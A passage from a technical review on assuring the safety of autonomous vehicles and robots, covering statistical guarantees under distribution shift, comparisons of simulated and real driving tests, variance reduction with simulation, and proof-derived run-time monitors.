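The confidence figures should be read cautiously for two reasons. First, the theorem for new environments supports using the worst tile's value, which Peper and colleagues call their most conservative way of combining the tiles, but the experiments report the median. They chose the median because tiles with little data produce very low and unstable values. However, the median can be 70% even when 40% of the tiles have values near zero, and for a drone those could be the tiles next to the wall. Second, the published algorithm divides α among the possible reports within a tile but not among the tiles, so the confidence that every range in the model is right is lower than 1 − α.

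### When the conditions change

Every probability in this section depends on the sampling conditions. Akella and colleagues' Λ holds for new states and commands drawn in the same way on the same equipment, but might be too small on a slippery floor. The coverage bound for reachable sets has the same limitation. Peper and colleagues' method can give a warning about a new environment, but only if the new data came from that environment.

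The most direct approach is to collect fresh samples where the system will work. According to *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), if k of N runs from randomly drawn starting states are unsafe, the probability of a safe run follows a Beta(N − k, k + 1) distribution. With 1,000 runs and no failures, we can be 95% confident that at least 99.7% of runs are safe. With five failures, this drops to about 99%. However, engineers have to run the system in the deployment conditions before they know it is safe there.

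Other methods adapt conformal prediction, which uses a list of past errors to set an upper limit on the next one. With 99 recorded errors, the next error will be no larger than the 90th smallest with probability at least 90%, provided that the old and new cases are exchangeable. If the same conditions will occur in different proportions in deployment, engineers can weight the old cases to match, as in *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026). For example, if rain made up 10% of the tests but will make up 40% of journeys, each rainy test has to count six times as much as a dry one. This requires knowing the new proportions, and it can't account for conditions that were never tested, such as snow.

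Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, instead calculate reachable sets that hold for every real distribution within a chosen distance τ of the simulator's. One way to measure this distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. If τ = 0.02 and the engineers want the sets to miss at most 5% of real runs, they have to make them miss no more than about 3% of simulated ones:

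allowed misses in simulation ≈ ε − τ = 0.05 − 0.02 = 0.03.

If τ is 0.05 or more, no guarantee is possible, because runs outside the sets could be 5 percentage points more likely in the real world than in the simulator. To guarantee at most one miss in a million this way, engineers would need a simulator whose probabilities were accurate to better than one in a million. Hashemi and colleagues leave the choice of τ to the user.

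Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, write that the size of the shift cannot be known without prior knowledge. They narrow the problem by assuming that the environment depends on something the vehicle can observe, such as traffic density. A generative model produces artificial prediction errors for the current conditions, and the planner adds a further margin in case that model is wrong. They tested this in a simulated corridor with one vehicle and two moving obstacles, using ten environments increasingly different from the original. Margins based on the original environment led to frequent safety violations when the vehicle planned its whole route at the start. The version with the further margin met its 90% target for predictions and was almost perfectly safe in all ten environments.

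Five of the ten environments had supplied training data for the generative model, and four of the other five lay between those, so the test mostly measured interpolation. For conditions without data, Rahaman and colleagues estimate the shift from the nearest conditions that have data. They leave to future work the case where other road users react to the vehicle.

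## Running the same tests in simulation and in reality

Engineers can find out how far a simulator departs from reality by running the same test in both and comparing the results. Real tests are slow and expensive, so most of these experiments are small. But engineers can use even a few real tests to correct the results of many simulated ones.

### A pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues made the comparison with a full-size car, a Lincoln MKZ. It ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system from January 2019, so the results come from software that is now very old. The team scanned part of GoMentum Station, a test site in California, and built a virtual copy of it in the LGSVL simulator. In their scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses the road, hesitates partway and then walks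 on. Each test case sets when the pedestrian starts, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate.

A run counted as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 m of the centre of the pedestrian. This limit is tight because the front bumper is 2.1 m from the car's centre. The team simulated 1,294 random cases, and 2% were unsafe. They tested seven cases on the track: two unsafe (F), three safe with unsafe neighbours among the simulated cases (M), and two safe with only safe neighbours (S). A dummy on a motorised platform played the pedestrian. Eight people needed half a day to set up the equipment and another half a day for about 25 runs, of which 23 counted.

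| Case | Closest distance in simulation (m) | Closest distance in each track run (m) | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 | 7.20, 7.89 | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 | 0 of 3 |
| S2 | 5.95 | 6.36, 9.00 | 0 of 2 |

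Of the eight runs that the simulator predicted would be unsafe, five were, and in one of those five the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs it predicted would be safe, 14 were. If the simulator had no predictive value and the runs were independent, a split this lopsided would occur less than 1% of the time. The simulator therefore helped the team find dangerous tests. Picking simulated cases at random would have produced one only about once in 50 tries.

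The success rates themselves are much less certain. For five out of eight, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 24% to 91%, and for 14 out of 15 it runs from about 68% to 99.8%. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, because the eight "unsafe" runs repeat only two test cases, and all 23 runs come from one junction and one car.

Simulation wrongly predicted that case M3 would be safe. The car came within 1.94 m of the dummy on the track, compared with 5.85 m in simulation. The simulated distance was the second largest of the seven, so the only sign of danger was that similar cases had been unsafe in simulation.

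Some of the disagreement comes from the track equipment. An operator started the dummy by hand when a countdown ended, so no two runs had quite the same timing. To remove this source of error, Fremont and colleagues took four track runs with accurate position records, worked out the actual timing of each, and simulated each run five more times with that timing. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which allows for shifts in time but keeps events in order. The distance between a track run and its simulations averaged between 5.1 and 10.9, in units that count a metre and a second equally. The five simulations of a run differed by only 1.1 to 3.7 on average.

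These distances are too large for a safety proof in simulation to hold on the track. With a distance of 5, engineers would need a gap of at least 7.5 m in simulation to guarantee 2.5 m on the track, and none of the seven cases had more than 5.95 m. Fremont and colleagues also conclude that their simulator was not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car.

The team suspects several causes for the differences between the simulated and real runs. The simulated car turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator handled a slight uphill slope badly. Apollo would not start from the real car's exact starting position, so the team had to move the simulated car slightly. The simulated laser scanner may have returned fewer points than the real one, and Apollo ran on different computers in the two settings, which affects its timing. The simulator itself is deterministic,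 so timing may also explain why identical simulations gave different results.

The recordings also suggest why the car behaved unsafely in six runs. In the crash, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another run, it predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the other four, it switched between giving way and going first. A simulator can cause that sort of switching without perfect images, which may be why so many of its predictions were correct.

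### Small cars and simulators that disagree

Small vehicles allow many more tests. Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021), in *Mind the Gap!*, compared a 1:16 scale electric car with a virtual copy on an 11 m track. They trained three designs of lane-keeping neural network twice each, once on real images and once on simulated ones. Each of the six networks could drive 50 laps without leaving the track in the environment it was trained for.

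The team then degraded the camera images during driving, with noise, blur, artificial fog and other effects at five strengths. They ran the resulting 285 test configurations in both environments and scored each run by whether the car left the track, whether it recovered, and how early the failure happened. The scores matched in 58% of configurations, the real car scored worse in 27%, and the simulated car scored worse in 15%. The car left the track without recovering in 152 simulated runs and 191 real ones.

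Deliberate attacks had the opposite effect. When the team altered the images with patterns computed to make the network steer the wrong way, the simulated car did worse than the real one in 16 of 36 configurations and better in none. Stocco and colleagues think simulated images are easier to attack because they are so clean and predictable. A simulator can therefore make a car seem safer in fog than it is, and also more vulnerable to attack.

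Testers most need to know how often a configuration that passes in simulation fails on the road. In this study, 25 of the 86 configurations that passed in simulation (29%) failed in reality. The networks' own uncertainty helped to predict which ones. Testing only the 42 configurations with higher uncertainty in simulation would have found 21 of the 25 failures with about half as many real tests. The paper gives the share of severe failures missed as 5%, but it divides the four missed failures by all 86 configurations. Divided by the 21 severe failures, the share is 19%.

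With clean images, the steering commands did not differ significantly between the two environments, but the cars' positions in the lane did, and the real car's path was less smooth. Stocco and colleagues point out that if they had compared only the steering commands, they would have concluded that the simulator matched reality well. The real car responds with delays that the simulator lacks, and small errors build up through the feedback loop. Engineers call a test closed-loop if it includes this feedback, and open-loop if the software only processes recorded images.

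To find out which part of a simulator causes the mismatch, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, replaced the simulated parts with real ones in stages. They used a small car that had to avoid obstacles in two rooms, and four set-ups:

- Everything was simulated.
- A real car drove around the room, but its software received simulated images.
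- A real car used its own camera, and the software added virtual obstacles to the images.
- Everything was real.

Over hundreds of tests with two driving systems, errors in simulated sensing affected the car's behaviour more than errors in simulated motion did. Tests with virtual obstacles in real images came closest to the fully real tests, and the car can't damage anything by hitting a virtual obstacle. But the obstacles stood still and the car was small. At motorway speeds, where tyre grip and braking matter more, errors in simulated motion may well be more important.

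Researchers can also compare two simulators with each other, since at least one must be wrong wherever they disagree. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested a pedestrian warning system in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used a very simple scene, a straight road with one pedestrian crossing from the right. A search algorithm found 400 dangerous situations in each simulator. The team counted a safety violation if the car hit or nearly hit a pedestrian the system had failed to detect.

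PreScan produced 229 violations, of which only 78 (34%) recurred in Pro-SiVIC. Pro-SiVIC produced 236, of which 212 (90%) recurred in PreScan. In 106 of the 151 PreScan violations that did not recur, the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other, so the simulators differed in movement as well as detection. Another 38 situations were safe in PreScan but led to violations in Pro-SiVIC. The only diagnosis both simulators supported was that the system fails when the car travels at 72 km/h or more.

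Some violations are bound to disappear in a comparison like this, because an algorithm that searches one simulator for the worst outcomes will also find situations that look bad because of that simulator's errors. This effect may also have made Fremont and colleagues' unsafe predictions less reliable than their safe ones. It does not explain why so many more violations disappeared in one direction than in the other.

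Borg and colleagues recommend testing in more than one simulator. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) combined the results of two general-purpose simulators, giving priority to failures that occurred in both. The combined results predicted failures in a digital twin, a virtual copy of a particular vehicle, better than either simulator alone. But the digital twin is also a model, and adding a second simulator can't reveal an error that all three share.

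### How closely newer simulators match real drives

Many newer simulators rebuild a scene from recordings of a real drive. One common technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a huge number of soft coloured blobs that a computer can quickly draw from new viewpoints. The simulated car can then leave the recorded path and still receive realistic images.

Developers often measure the realism of these images with open-loop tests. *RealEngine* (2025) reports that planned routes scored about 1% differently on real images and on images from the RealEngine simulator. *DecoupleGS* (2026) gives figures for UniAD, a neural driving system, using real images and images from four simulators:

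| Source of images | Average error of the planned path (m) | Minimum time to collision (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Real camera | 0.76 | 3.5 |
| DecoupleGS | 0.82 | 3.3 |
| HUGSIM | 0.94 | 2.8 |
| OASim | 1.02 | 2.9 |
| RealEngine | 1.15 | 2.4 |

In this comparison RealEngine came last, with a path error 51% larger than on real images. The two papers used different driving systems and different scores, so both results may be correct. A simulator's realism depends on how it is used, so a manufacturer would need to measure it with its own software. In both papers, a simulator's developers did the measuring, and their own simulator did well. All four simulators gave shorter times to collision than real images did, so on this measure they are more likely to cause false alarms than false confidence.

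There is less evidence from closed-loop tests. *Cam2Sim* (2026) ran the same driving system three times each in the real world, a standard simulator, and a simulator with Gaussian-splatting images. The splatting images produced paths closer to the real ones, but the paper calls its results preliminary. *Industrial-Grade Sensor Simulation via Gaussian Splatting* (2025) re-drove 50 recorded clips of a car following another vehicle or having one cut in front of it. It measured how far the simulated car drifted from the real path, once with simulated sensor data and once with the perception results from the real drive. The two drift measurements differed little relative to the distance driven, which suggests that the simulated sensors added little error. The test can't show how much drift came from the simulated traffic and vehicle dynamics, because both versions used them.

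Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) report stronger figures in *Sim2Val*. They reconstructed 138 events at junctions and 75 on bends from real road tests of an automated car, using a simulator that NVIDIA identifies as AlpaSim. Each simulation replayed two seconds of the recording and then let the driving software control the car for eight seconds. The correlation between real and simulated results was above 0.9 for both the distance to the nearest vehicle and the car's position in its lane.

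Some of that agreement probably comes from the scenes rather than the driving. If the nearest lorry was 3 m away in a narrow street and 40 m away on an open road, a reconstruction will preserve most of that difference even if the simulated car steers badly.

A high correlation also doesn't mean that the simulated and real results are equal. A simulator that always reported half of the true failure rate would have a perfect correlation of 1. Researchers who compare several control programs therefore often add a second measure, the mean maximum rank violation, which *SimFoundry* (2026) describes. For each program, they find the others that the simulator ranks on the wrong side of it and take the largest difference between its real-world score and theirs. They then average these differences over all the programs. Suppose three programs succeed in 90%, 80% and 40% of real trials. If the simulator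 swaps the top two, the violations are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and the mean is about 0.07. If it swaps the bottom two, the mean is about 0.27.

*Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) recounts an earlier experiment with nine navigation programs on a small robot. Their real and simulated success rates had a correlation of only 0.18, and the simulator reversed the order of nine of the 36 pairs. After the researchers tuned the simulator, the correlation rose to 0.844. A fair test of the tuned simulator would need programs that weren't used in the tuning. A reliable ranking would help a developer choose between programs, but it wouldn't show whether the best one is safe.

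The wider literature has similar weaknesses. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies and found that 132 compared simulation with reality directly. Only 61 of the 235 reported more than one of four kinds of measurement: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Without several of these measurements, researchers can't tell whether better images lead to more accurate test verdicts.

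### Correcting many simulated tests with a few real ones

An imperfect simulator can still help engineers learn more from real tests. Suppose they want to know the average of some real quantity, such as how close a car comes to other vehicles. They run n tests both in reality and in simulation, and k more in simulation only. If they average the n real results, the variance of their estimate is s²/n, where s² is the variance of the real results across tests.

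The estimate may be wrong because the n real tests happened to be easy ones, and the simulator can reveal this. If those n tests also went better in simulation than the other k did, they were probably easier than usual, and the engineers should lower their estimate. Statisticians call this the method of control variates. Luo and colleagues apply it as follows:

estimate = F̄ − b(Ḡ − Ḡ′)

F̄ is the average real result for n tests, Ḡ is the average simulated result for the same tests, Ḡ′ is the average simulated result for the k other tests, and b sets the size of the correction. If all the tests come from the same population, Ḡ and Ḡ′ are equal on average. A constant error in the simulator, such as overstating every distance by 2 m, cancels out because it adds the same amount to both.

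To choose b, let g² be the variance of the simulated results and r their correlation with the real ones. The paired tests and the simulated-only tests are independent, so their variances add:

V = (s² − 2b·r·s·g + b²g²)/n + b²g²/k

Setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives the best value:

b = (r·s/g) · k/(n + k)

Putting this back into the formula for V gives

V = (s²/n) · (1 − r² · k/(n + k)).

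The same result can also be written as

V = s²(1 − r²)/n + s²r²/(n + k).

The simulator predicts a share r² of the variation between tests, and the engineers can average that share over all n + k tests. They can average the rest only over the n real tests, so running more simulations won't reduce the first term.

Luo and colleagues report r² = 0.568 for one class of junction scenarios. They were comparing two types of simulation, a cheap one in which other road users follow fixed paths and a more expensive one in which they react. The figure therefore illustrates the formula but does not measure agreement with real roads. With 565 paired tests and 1,320 additional cheap ones,

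1 − 0.568 × 1,320/1,885 ≈ 0.60,

so the variance falls by about 40%. Here is what the same correlation would do for 100 real tests:

| Additional simulated tests | Remaining variance | Equivalent number of real tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100 |
| 100 | 72% | 140 |
| 200 | 62% | 161 |
| 1,000 | 48% | 207 |
| Unlimited | 43% | 231 |

The first few hundred simulations bring most of the benefit. The best ratio of simulated to real tests also depends on their relative cost. If a real test costs 100 times as much as a simulated one, the formula implies that engineers should run between 11 and 12 simulated tests for every real one at this correlation.

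The gains were larger on real roads because the correlation was higher. At junctions, the variance of the estimated average distance to the nearest vehicle fell by 83%, so 138 real tests gave as precise an estimate as about 807 would have without simulation. The smallest of the four variance reductions in the road data was 69.5%.

The method barely helped with a four-legged robot that had to walk at a commanded velocity. The robot's errors in simulation correlated at only 0.07 with its real errors, and the variance fell by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance was still only 6% lower than with the 200 real tests alone. They write that matching this result without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. That figure appears to leave out the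 real tests used to train the network. If we count those, the gain is equivalent to about 13 extra real tests.

### Prediction-powered inference

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, use a related method in a framework called SureSim. Prediction-powered inference combines a few trusted measurements with many cheap predictions:

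estimate = average of all simulated results + average of (real − simulated) over the paired tests

The second term is called the rectifier because it corrects the simulator's average error. If a robot succeeds in 80% of 2,000 simulated trials but does 10 percentage points worse in reality than in simulation over 60 paired trials, the estimate is 70%.

This is close to the control-variate formula with b fixed at 1. Fixing b makes the method simpler, but a poor simulator can then make the estimate worse. The variance of the difference between real and simulated results is s² + g² − 2r·s·g. If the real and simulated results have equal variance, this becomes 2s²(1 − r), which is smaller than s² only when r is above 0.5. If r is below 0.5, the engineers would get a better estimate from the real tests alone.

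Badithela and colleagues chose this approach because they want confidence intervals that are valid even for small samples. They object that Sim2Val estimates its variance from the paired tests, so with few tests the estimate may be too low and the interval too narrow. SureSim's intervals are valid provided only that scores have a known minimum and maximum and that tests are drawn at random from the conditions of interest. When the team checked both methods using one simulator in place of reality, their results suggested that control-variate intervals can become less reliable as the number of simulated tests grows.

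In their real experiments, a robot arm had to pick up toy kitchen objects and put them down in the right place. They had about 120 real objects with matching 3D models, and they repeatedly drew 60 of these as the paired sample. They tested a diffusion policy, which is a type of control program, trained on a single task, and π₀, a general-purpose robot model they had adapted to the arm.

| Program | Starting positions | Correlation | Real trials saved |
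|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion policy | 5 | 0.72 | Over 25% |
| π₀ | 4 | 0.59 | Over 20% |
| π₀ | 3 of the same 4 | −0.05 | None |

The benefit is modest. For the diffusion policy, 700 additional simulations reduced the width of the confidence interval for the average score from 0.187 to 0.16, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The two results for π₀ differ only in whether they include the hardest starting position. Without it, the correlation disappears. The simulator correctly predicted that this position was harder than the other three, but not how the robot's performance would vary within those three. A correlation therefore depends on the mix of tests as well as on the simulator. The high correlations on real roads may also depend on the mix of crowded and empty scenes.

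Both methods assume that the additional simulated tests come from the same population as the real ones. In the robot experiments, the additional objects came from a separate collection of 3D models. The researchers removed models with no counterpart among the real objects, but if the remaining models were easier to grasp on average than the real objects, the estimate would be too high and the rectifier would not correct it. Car companies have a similar problem when they save mainly the interesting or dangerous parts of their drives.

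### Rare crashes and good averages

Both methods are much less useful for rare crashes. Suppose we score each test as 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and that crashes are equally rare in reality and in simulation. The correlation r is then approximately the share of real crashes that the simulator reproduces in the same test. If it reproduces a third of them, about the rate at which PreScan's violations recurred in Pro-SiVIC, r² is about 0.11, and even unlimited simulation would reduce the variance by only 11%. To reach r² = 0.568, the simulator would have to reproduce three crashes in four.

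Engineers can't measure this share on ordinary drives. If none of the 138 junction events ended in a crash, those events can't show whether the simulator would have reproduced one. Each pair that includes a crash requires a real crash, and a fatal one takes tens of millions of miles of driving to occur. A correlation of 0.995 for the distance to the nearest vehicle shows that the simulator works well in normal driving, but a crash may involve a skid, a sensor fault or a person behaving unusually, and the simulator's developers have the least data on those conditions.

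Luo and colleagues accept that an average may not capture what matters for safety. They estimate that the average distance to the nearest vehicle at junctions is 9.6 m, but that average could include some collisions. Similarly, if turns across fast traffic make up 0.5% of a car's journeys, and the car fails at half of them but never fails anywhere else, its overall success rate is 99.75%. A more precise estimate of that rate would not reveal the problem.

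The engineers could estimate the success rate separately for each type of situation. But each type would need its own real tests and its own correlation, which may be much lower than the overall one, as it was for π₀. An average can hide a bad case even in a set as small as Fremont and colleagues' 23 track runs. The cases that had passed in simulation were safe in 14 of 15 runs on the track, but one of them, M3, was unsafe in one of its three runs.

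## Checking the model while the system runs

Tests before release can only sample the runs a machine will make. A run-time monitor, a small program that works alongside the controller, checks whether the current run has stayed within the model so far. A computer can do this many times a second if the car's sensors measure the right quantities. The monitor can't establish the bridging claim that the model allows every run possible in the world.

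### From a proof to a monitor

Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, derive monitors from safety proofs about hybrid models, which combine a program's separate decisions with equations for continuous motion. The proofs have the form

A → [(ctrl; plant)*] S.

Here ctrl is the controller's decision and plant is the physical motion that follows it. The star means the two repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". If A holds at the start, the safety condition S always holds.

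Monitoring S would be simple but useless, because if S is "no collision", the monitor would detect a violation only after the car had crashed. Platzer's *Verified Models & Verified Runtime Validation* considers how to monitor the other parts of the formula. If sensors can measure A, a monitor can check it before the machine starts and keep the machine off if A doesn't hold. A monitor can also check each decision the controller makes and override a bad one. The plant's physics has no source code to inspect, so the monitor has to compare what happened with what the model allows.

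That comparison checks whether at least one run of the model leads from the previous reading to the current one. Doing this from scratch would mean solving differential equations while the car is moving, so ModelPlex uses a theorem prover to simplify the check in advance. The prover removes the conditions that always hold, leaving some arithmetic on two consecutive readings. Mitsch and Platzer warn that people who write these conditions by hand easily make mistakes. For example, if the model resets a clock to zero at the start of each cycle, they might require the next clock reading to be zero, even though time has passed since the reset.

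They prove that if the machine starts in a state that satisfies A, and every pair of consecutive readings passes the monitor, then the machine is safe at the latest reading. This holds because a modelled run from the first reading to the second, followed by one from the second to the third, is also a run of the model, and the proof covers every such run.

The monitor is also a program, so the rounding errors that undermine proofs about neural networks could affect it too. Mitsch and Platzer replace each number with a lower and an upper limit, so rounding can cause a false alarm but not a missed violation. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, extend the chain of proof to the executable code and test the resulting controller and monitors on commodity robot hardware. Their proofs don't establish that the physical surroundings match the model, so the monitors check that during operation.

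### A car that brakes on ice

*ModelPlex* uses a water tank that must not overflow as its running example, but a simplified car shows more clearly what an alarm can and can't do. The car is d metres from a stationary obstacle and travels at v metres per second. At least every 0.1 seconds, the controller chooses to hold the speed or brake. The model assumes that the brakes always slow the car by at least 8 m/s².

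Under that assumption, the car can stop within v²/16 metres. Holding the speed for one more cycle uses up another 0.1v metres. Suppose the engineers have proved that the car never hits the obstacle if d ≥ v²/16 at the start and the controller holds the speed only when

d ≥ v²/16 + 0.1v.

The monitor takes two consecutive readings, (d, v) and (d⁺, v⁺), recorded t seconds apart. While the car is moving, and if its deceleration is steady between readings, the monitor requires that

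- t ≤ 0.1;
- d⁺ = d − t(v + v⁺)/2;
- either v⁺ = v and d ≥ v²/16 + 0.1v, or v⁺ ≤ v − 8t.

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), the controller has to brake once the obstacle is less than 27 m away. If faulty software issued a command to hold the speed when the obstacle was 26.5 m away, a check on the controller's decision would discard the command and apply the brakes. No harm would follow, because the check runs before the command takes effect.

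Now suppose the controller does brake at 26.5 m, but the road is icy and the car slows by only 1 m/s². After 0.1 seconds, the speed should be at most 19.2 m/s. The measured speed is 19.9 m/s, so the monitor raises an alarm at the first opportunity. The fallback action is full braking, because that is what the engineers have proved safe, but the car is already braking fully. It needs 198 m to stop and has only 24.5 m, so it hits the obstacle at about 67 km/h.

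The same alarm could prevent the crash if it came earlier. Suppose the car brakes briefly 250 m from the obstacle to let another driver merge. The monitor gets the same two speed readings, and the fallback keeps the brakes on until the car stops, about 50 m short of the obstacle. Without the alarm, the controller could have released the brakes and held its speed until the obstacle was about 27 m away. The proof doesn't cover the fallback's stop, which succeeds only because the ice happens to allow braking at 1 m/s².

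The monitor also gets no information about the brakes while the car holds its speed, because the readings are the same on ice as on a dry road. It can check an assumption only when the machine does something whose result depends on whether the assumption is true.

### Readings that are slightly wrong

Real sensors are noisy, so a monitor that required readings to match the model exactly would raise alarms constantly. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) handles two kinds of inaccuracy. If an actuator doesn't follow its command exactly, as when a wheel slips, the monitor checks whether some amount of slip within the permitted range would explain the readings. If a sensor can be wrong by up to Δ, the monitor checks whether the model could have moved from some true value within Δ of the old reading to some true value within Δ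 of the new one.

A monitor that compares only two readings at a time can miss a gradual drift. Suppose the car's speed readings may be wrong by up to 0.1 m/s either way. The brakes should slow the car by at least 0.8 m/s in each cycle, but two errors in opposite directions could make the fall look 0.2 m/s smaller, so the monitor has to accept any fall of 0.6 m/s or more. If worn brakes slow the car by only 6.5 m/s², the speed falls by 0.65 m/s per cycle and every pair of readings passes.

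The 2018 paper therefore also describes a rolling monitor that carries forward what earlier readings have already ruled out. Here is what it would calculate for the worn brakes:

| Time (s) | Speed reading (m/s) | True speed, judged by this reading alone | Highest true speed that fits the model and earlier readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 20.00 | 19.90 to 20.10 | – |
| 0.1 | 19.35 | 19.25 to 19.45 | 19.30 |
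| 0.2 | 18.70 | 18.60 to 18.80 | 18.50 |

At 0.2 seconds, the reading implies a speed of at least 18.60 m/s, but the model and the earlier readings allow at most 18.50 m/s, so the monitor raises an alarm.

Mitsch and Platzer prove that both monitors preserve safety, provided the controller leaves enough margin for every true value that could have produced the readings. With the pairwise monitor, the undetected error can grow to 2Δ(n + 1) over n steps. For the car, this means planning for a deceleration of about 6 m/s² instead of 8, so stopping from 20 m/s would take about 33 m instead of 25 m. The rolling monitor needs less margin because the errors can't accumulate this way.

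Both guarantees assume that no sensor error exceeds Δ, and the monitor can't fully check this from the sensor's own readings. For example, if the Crazyflie drone that hit a wall always overestimated the distance by 20 mm, the error would cancel out when a monitor compared one estimate with the next, and the drone would appear to move as the model predicts. Mitsch and Platzer rely on sensor fusion, which compares several sensors, to detect such faults, but this works only if the sensors don't all make the same error.

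The monitor also takes readings only at intervals, so a brief violation could begin and end between them without being detected. To rule this out, engineers need a separate limit on how quickly the machine's motion can depart from the model.

### How often the monitors were wrong

Mitsch and Platzer tested their monitors in simulation, with random disturbances whose true values they recorded. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With noisy sensors, they made some mistakes:

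| Simulated system | Steps without an alarm that really fitted the model | Steps fitting the model that raised no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 100% | 81% |
| Water tank | 94% | 93% |
| Train control | 100% | 98% |

The aircraft's monitor therefore raised a false alarm in 19% of the steps in which nothing was wrong, although this figure comes from only five runs of 15 steps. The other two systems had 100 runs of 50 steps each. For the water tank, 6% of the steps that the monitor passed were really violations. To calculate the missed-detection rate, which is the share of all violations that the monitor passed, we would also need to know how many violations there were.

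Even the train's 2% false-alarm rate is high for a check that runs at every step. If false alarms were independent, about 64% of 50-step runs would have at least one. A train that braked at every alarm would be safe but hard to run on time, and its operators might be tempted to switch the monitor off. Engineers can widen the tolerances to reduce false alarms, but the proof then has to cover the wider range of behaviour.

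### Scoring the assumptions behind a proof

Learned perception is harder to monitor than brakes, because no instrument on the car detects when the camera network has missed a pedestrian. A novelty detector may flag an unusual image, but its alarm has no clear connection to the safety proof. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an unfamiliar image of a stop sign, which weakens a guarantee against collisions by an amount that isn't clear.

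Their alternative is to estimate the probability that the proof still applies. Engineers verify the system under stated assumptions and write down which combinations of them are enough for safety. For each assumption, they then build a monitor that gives a score between 0 and 1. They calibrate it on recorded data so that, for example, the assumption holds in about 80% of the cases that score 0.8. Finally, they combine the scores into one overall estimate.

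If the proof needs two independent assumptions, with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the combined score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the proof needs only one of two redundant sensors to work, and each scores 0.9, the combined score is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99. If fog can disable both sensors at once, 0.99 is too high.

Ruchkin and colleagues prove that the combined score, used as a prediction of safety, is wrong on average by at most

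e₁ + e₂ + e₃.

The first term bounds the chance that a real run is safe even though the model doesn't allow it. The second bounds the chance that a modelled run is safe even though it breaks the assumptions. The third is the error of the combined score as an estimate of whether the assumptions hold. An overcautious proof is therefore a poor predictor of safety, because the machine often stays safe after leaving the conditions the proof covers.

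They tested the method on two simulated systems with neural controllers. One was the mountain car, this time with a hill that was sometimes steeper than in the model. The other was an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline, with a 33% chance that a fin would stick and limit its turns. In each case, one monitor estimated whether the system's state was within the range the proof covered, and another checked whether recent measurements fitted the model.

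The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen safe case scored higher than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Random scores would give 0.5.

| Score | Mountain car | Underwater vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| State monitor alone | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Model-fit monitor alone | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of the two | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Combining the monitors helped in both systems. The Bayesian method did best on the underwater vehicle, but it needs data from both monitors running together, whereas the product method lets separate teams develop the monitors. When the assumptions failed, the mountain car reached the top in time in only 18% of cases, and the underwater vehicle stayed within range in only 6%.

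These scores are still far too inaccurate to be the only basis for judging whether a machine is safe. False-alarm and missed-detection rates depend on the score at which engineers set the alarm. As a rough illustration, if the scores of safe and unsafe cases followed bell curves of equal width, a value of 0.82 would mean false alarms in about a quarter of safe cases and missed detections in about a quarter of unsafe ones. On average, the product score also differed from the actual frequency of safety by 11 percentage points for the underwater vehicle and 13 for the mountain car.

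Ruchkin and colleagues then recalibrated the monitors with a heavier penalty for overconfidence. For the underwater vehicle, this removed the overconfidence but raised the average error of the product score from 11 to 31 points. For the mountain car, the worst overconfidence hardly changed, because the model-fit monitor became more overconfident in its highest scores. The paper suggests using such scores as an early warning, not as the final verdict on safety.

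Neither system had a network that interprets camera images, so these results do not show how well the method works for learned perception. Distribution shift could also make a perception monitor's scores unreliable just when engineers need them.

### Late alarms and fallbacks that rely on the same model

The crash on ice illustrates a general limit. Mitsch and Platzer prove that a fallback can always recover from a bad control decision, because it can replace the decision before it takes effect. When the physics departs from the model, their theorem holds only if the fallback acts from the moment the departure begins, but the monitor can't detect the departure until the next reading.

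Mitsch and Platzer's 2016 paper partly addresses this problem with a prediction monitor that checks one cycle ahead. The monitor assumes that the motion may deviate from the model by up to a stated amount. If such a deviation could take the machine out of the states from which the proof guarantees safety, the monitor hands control to the fallback. This leaves the machine enough margin to stay safe through one cycle of such deviation. They acknowledge that no guarantee is possible if the deviation has no limit.

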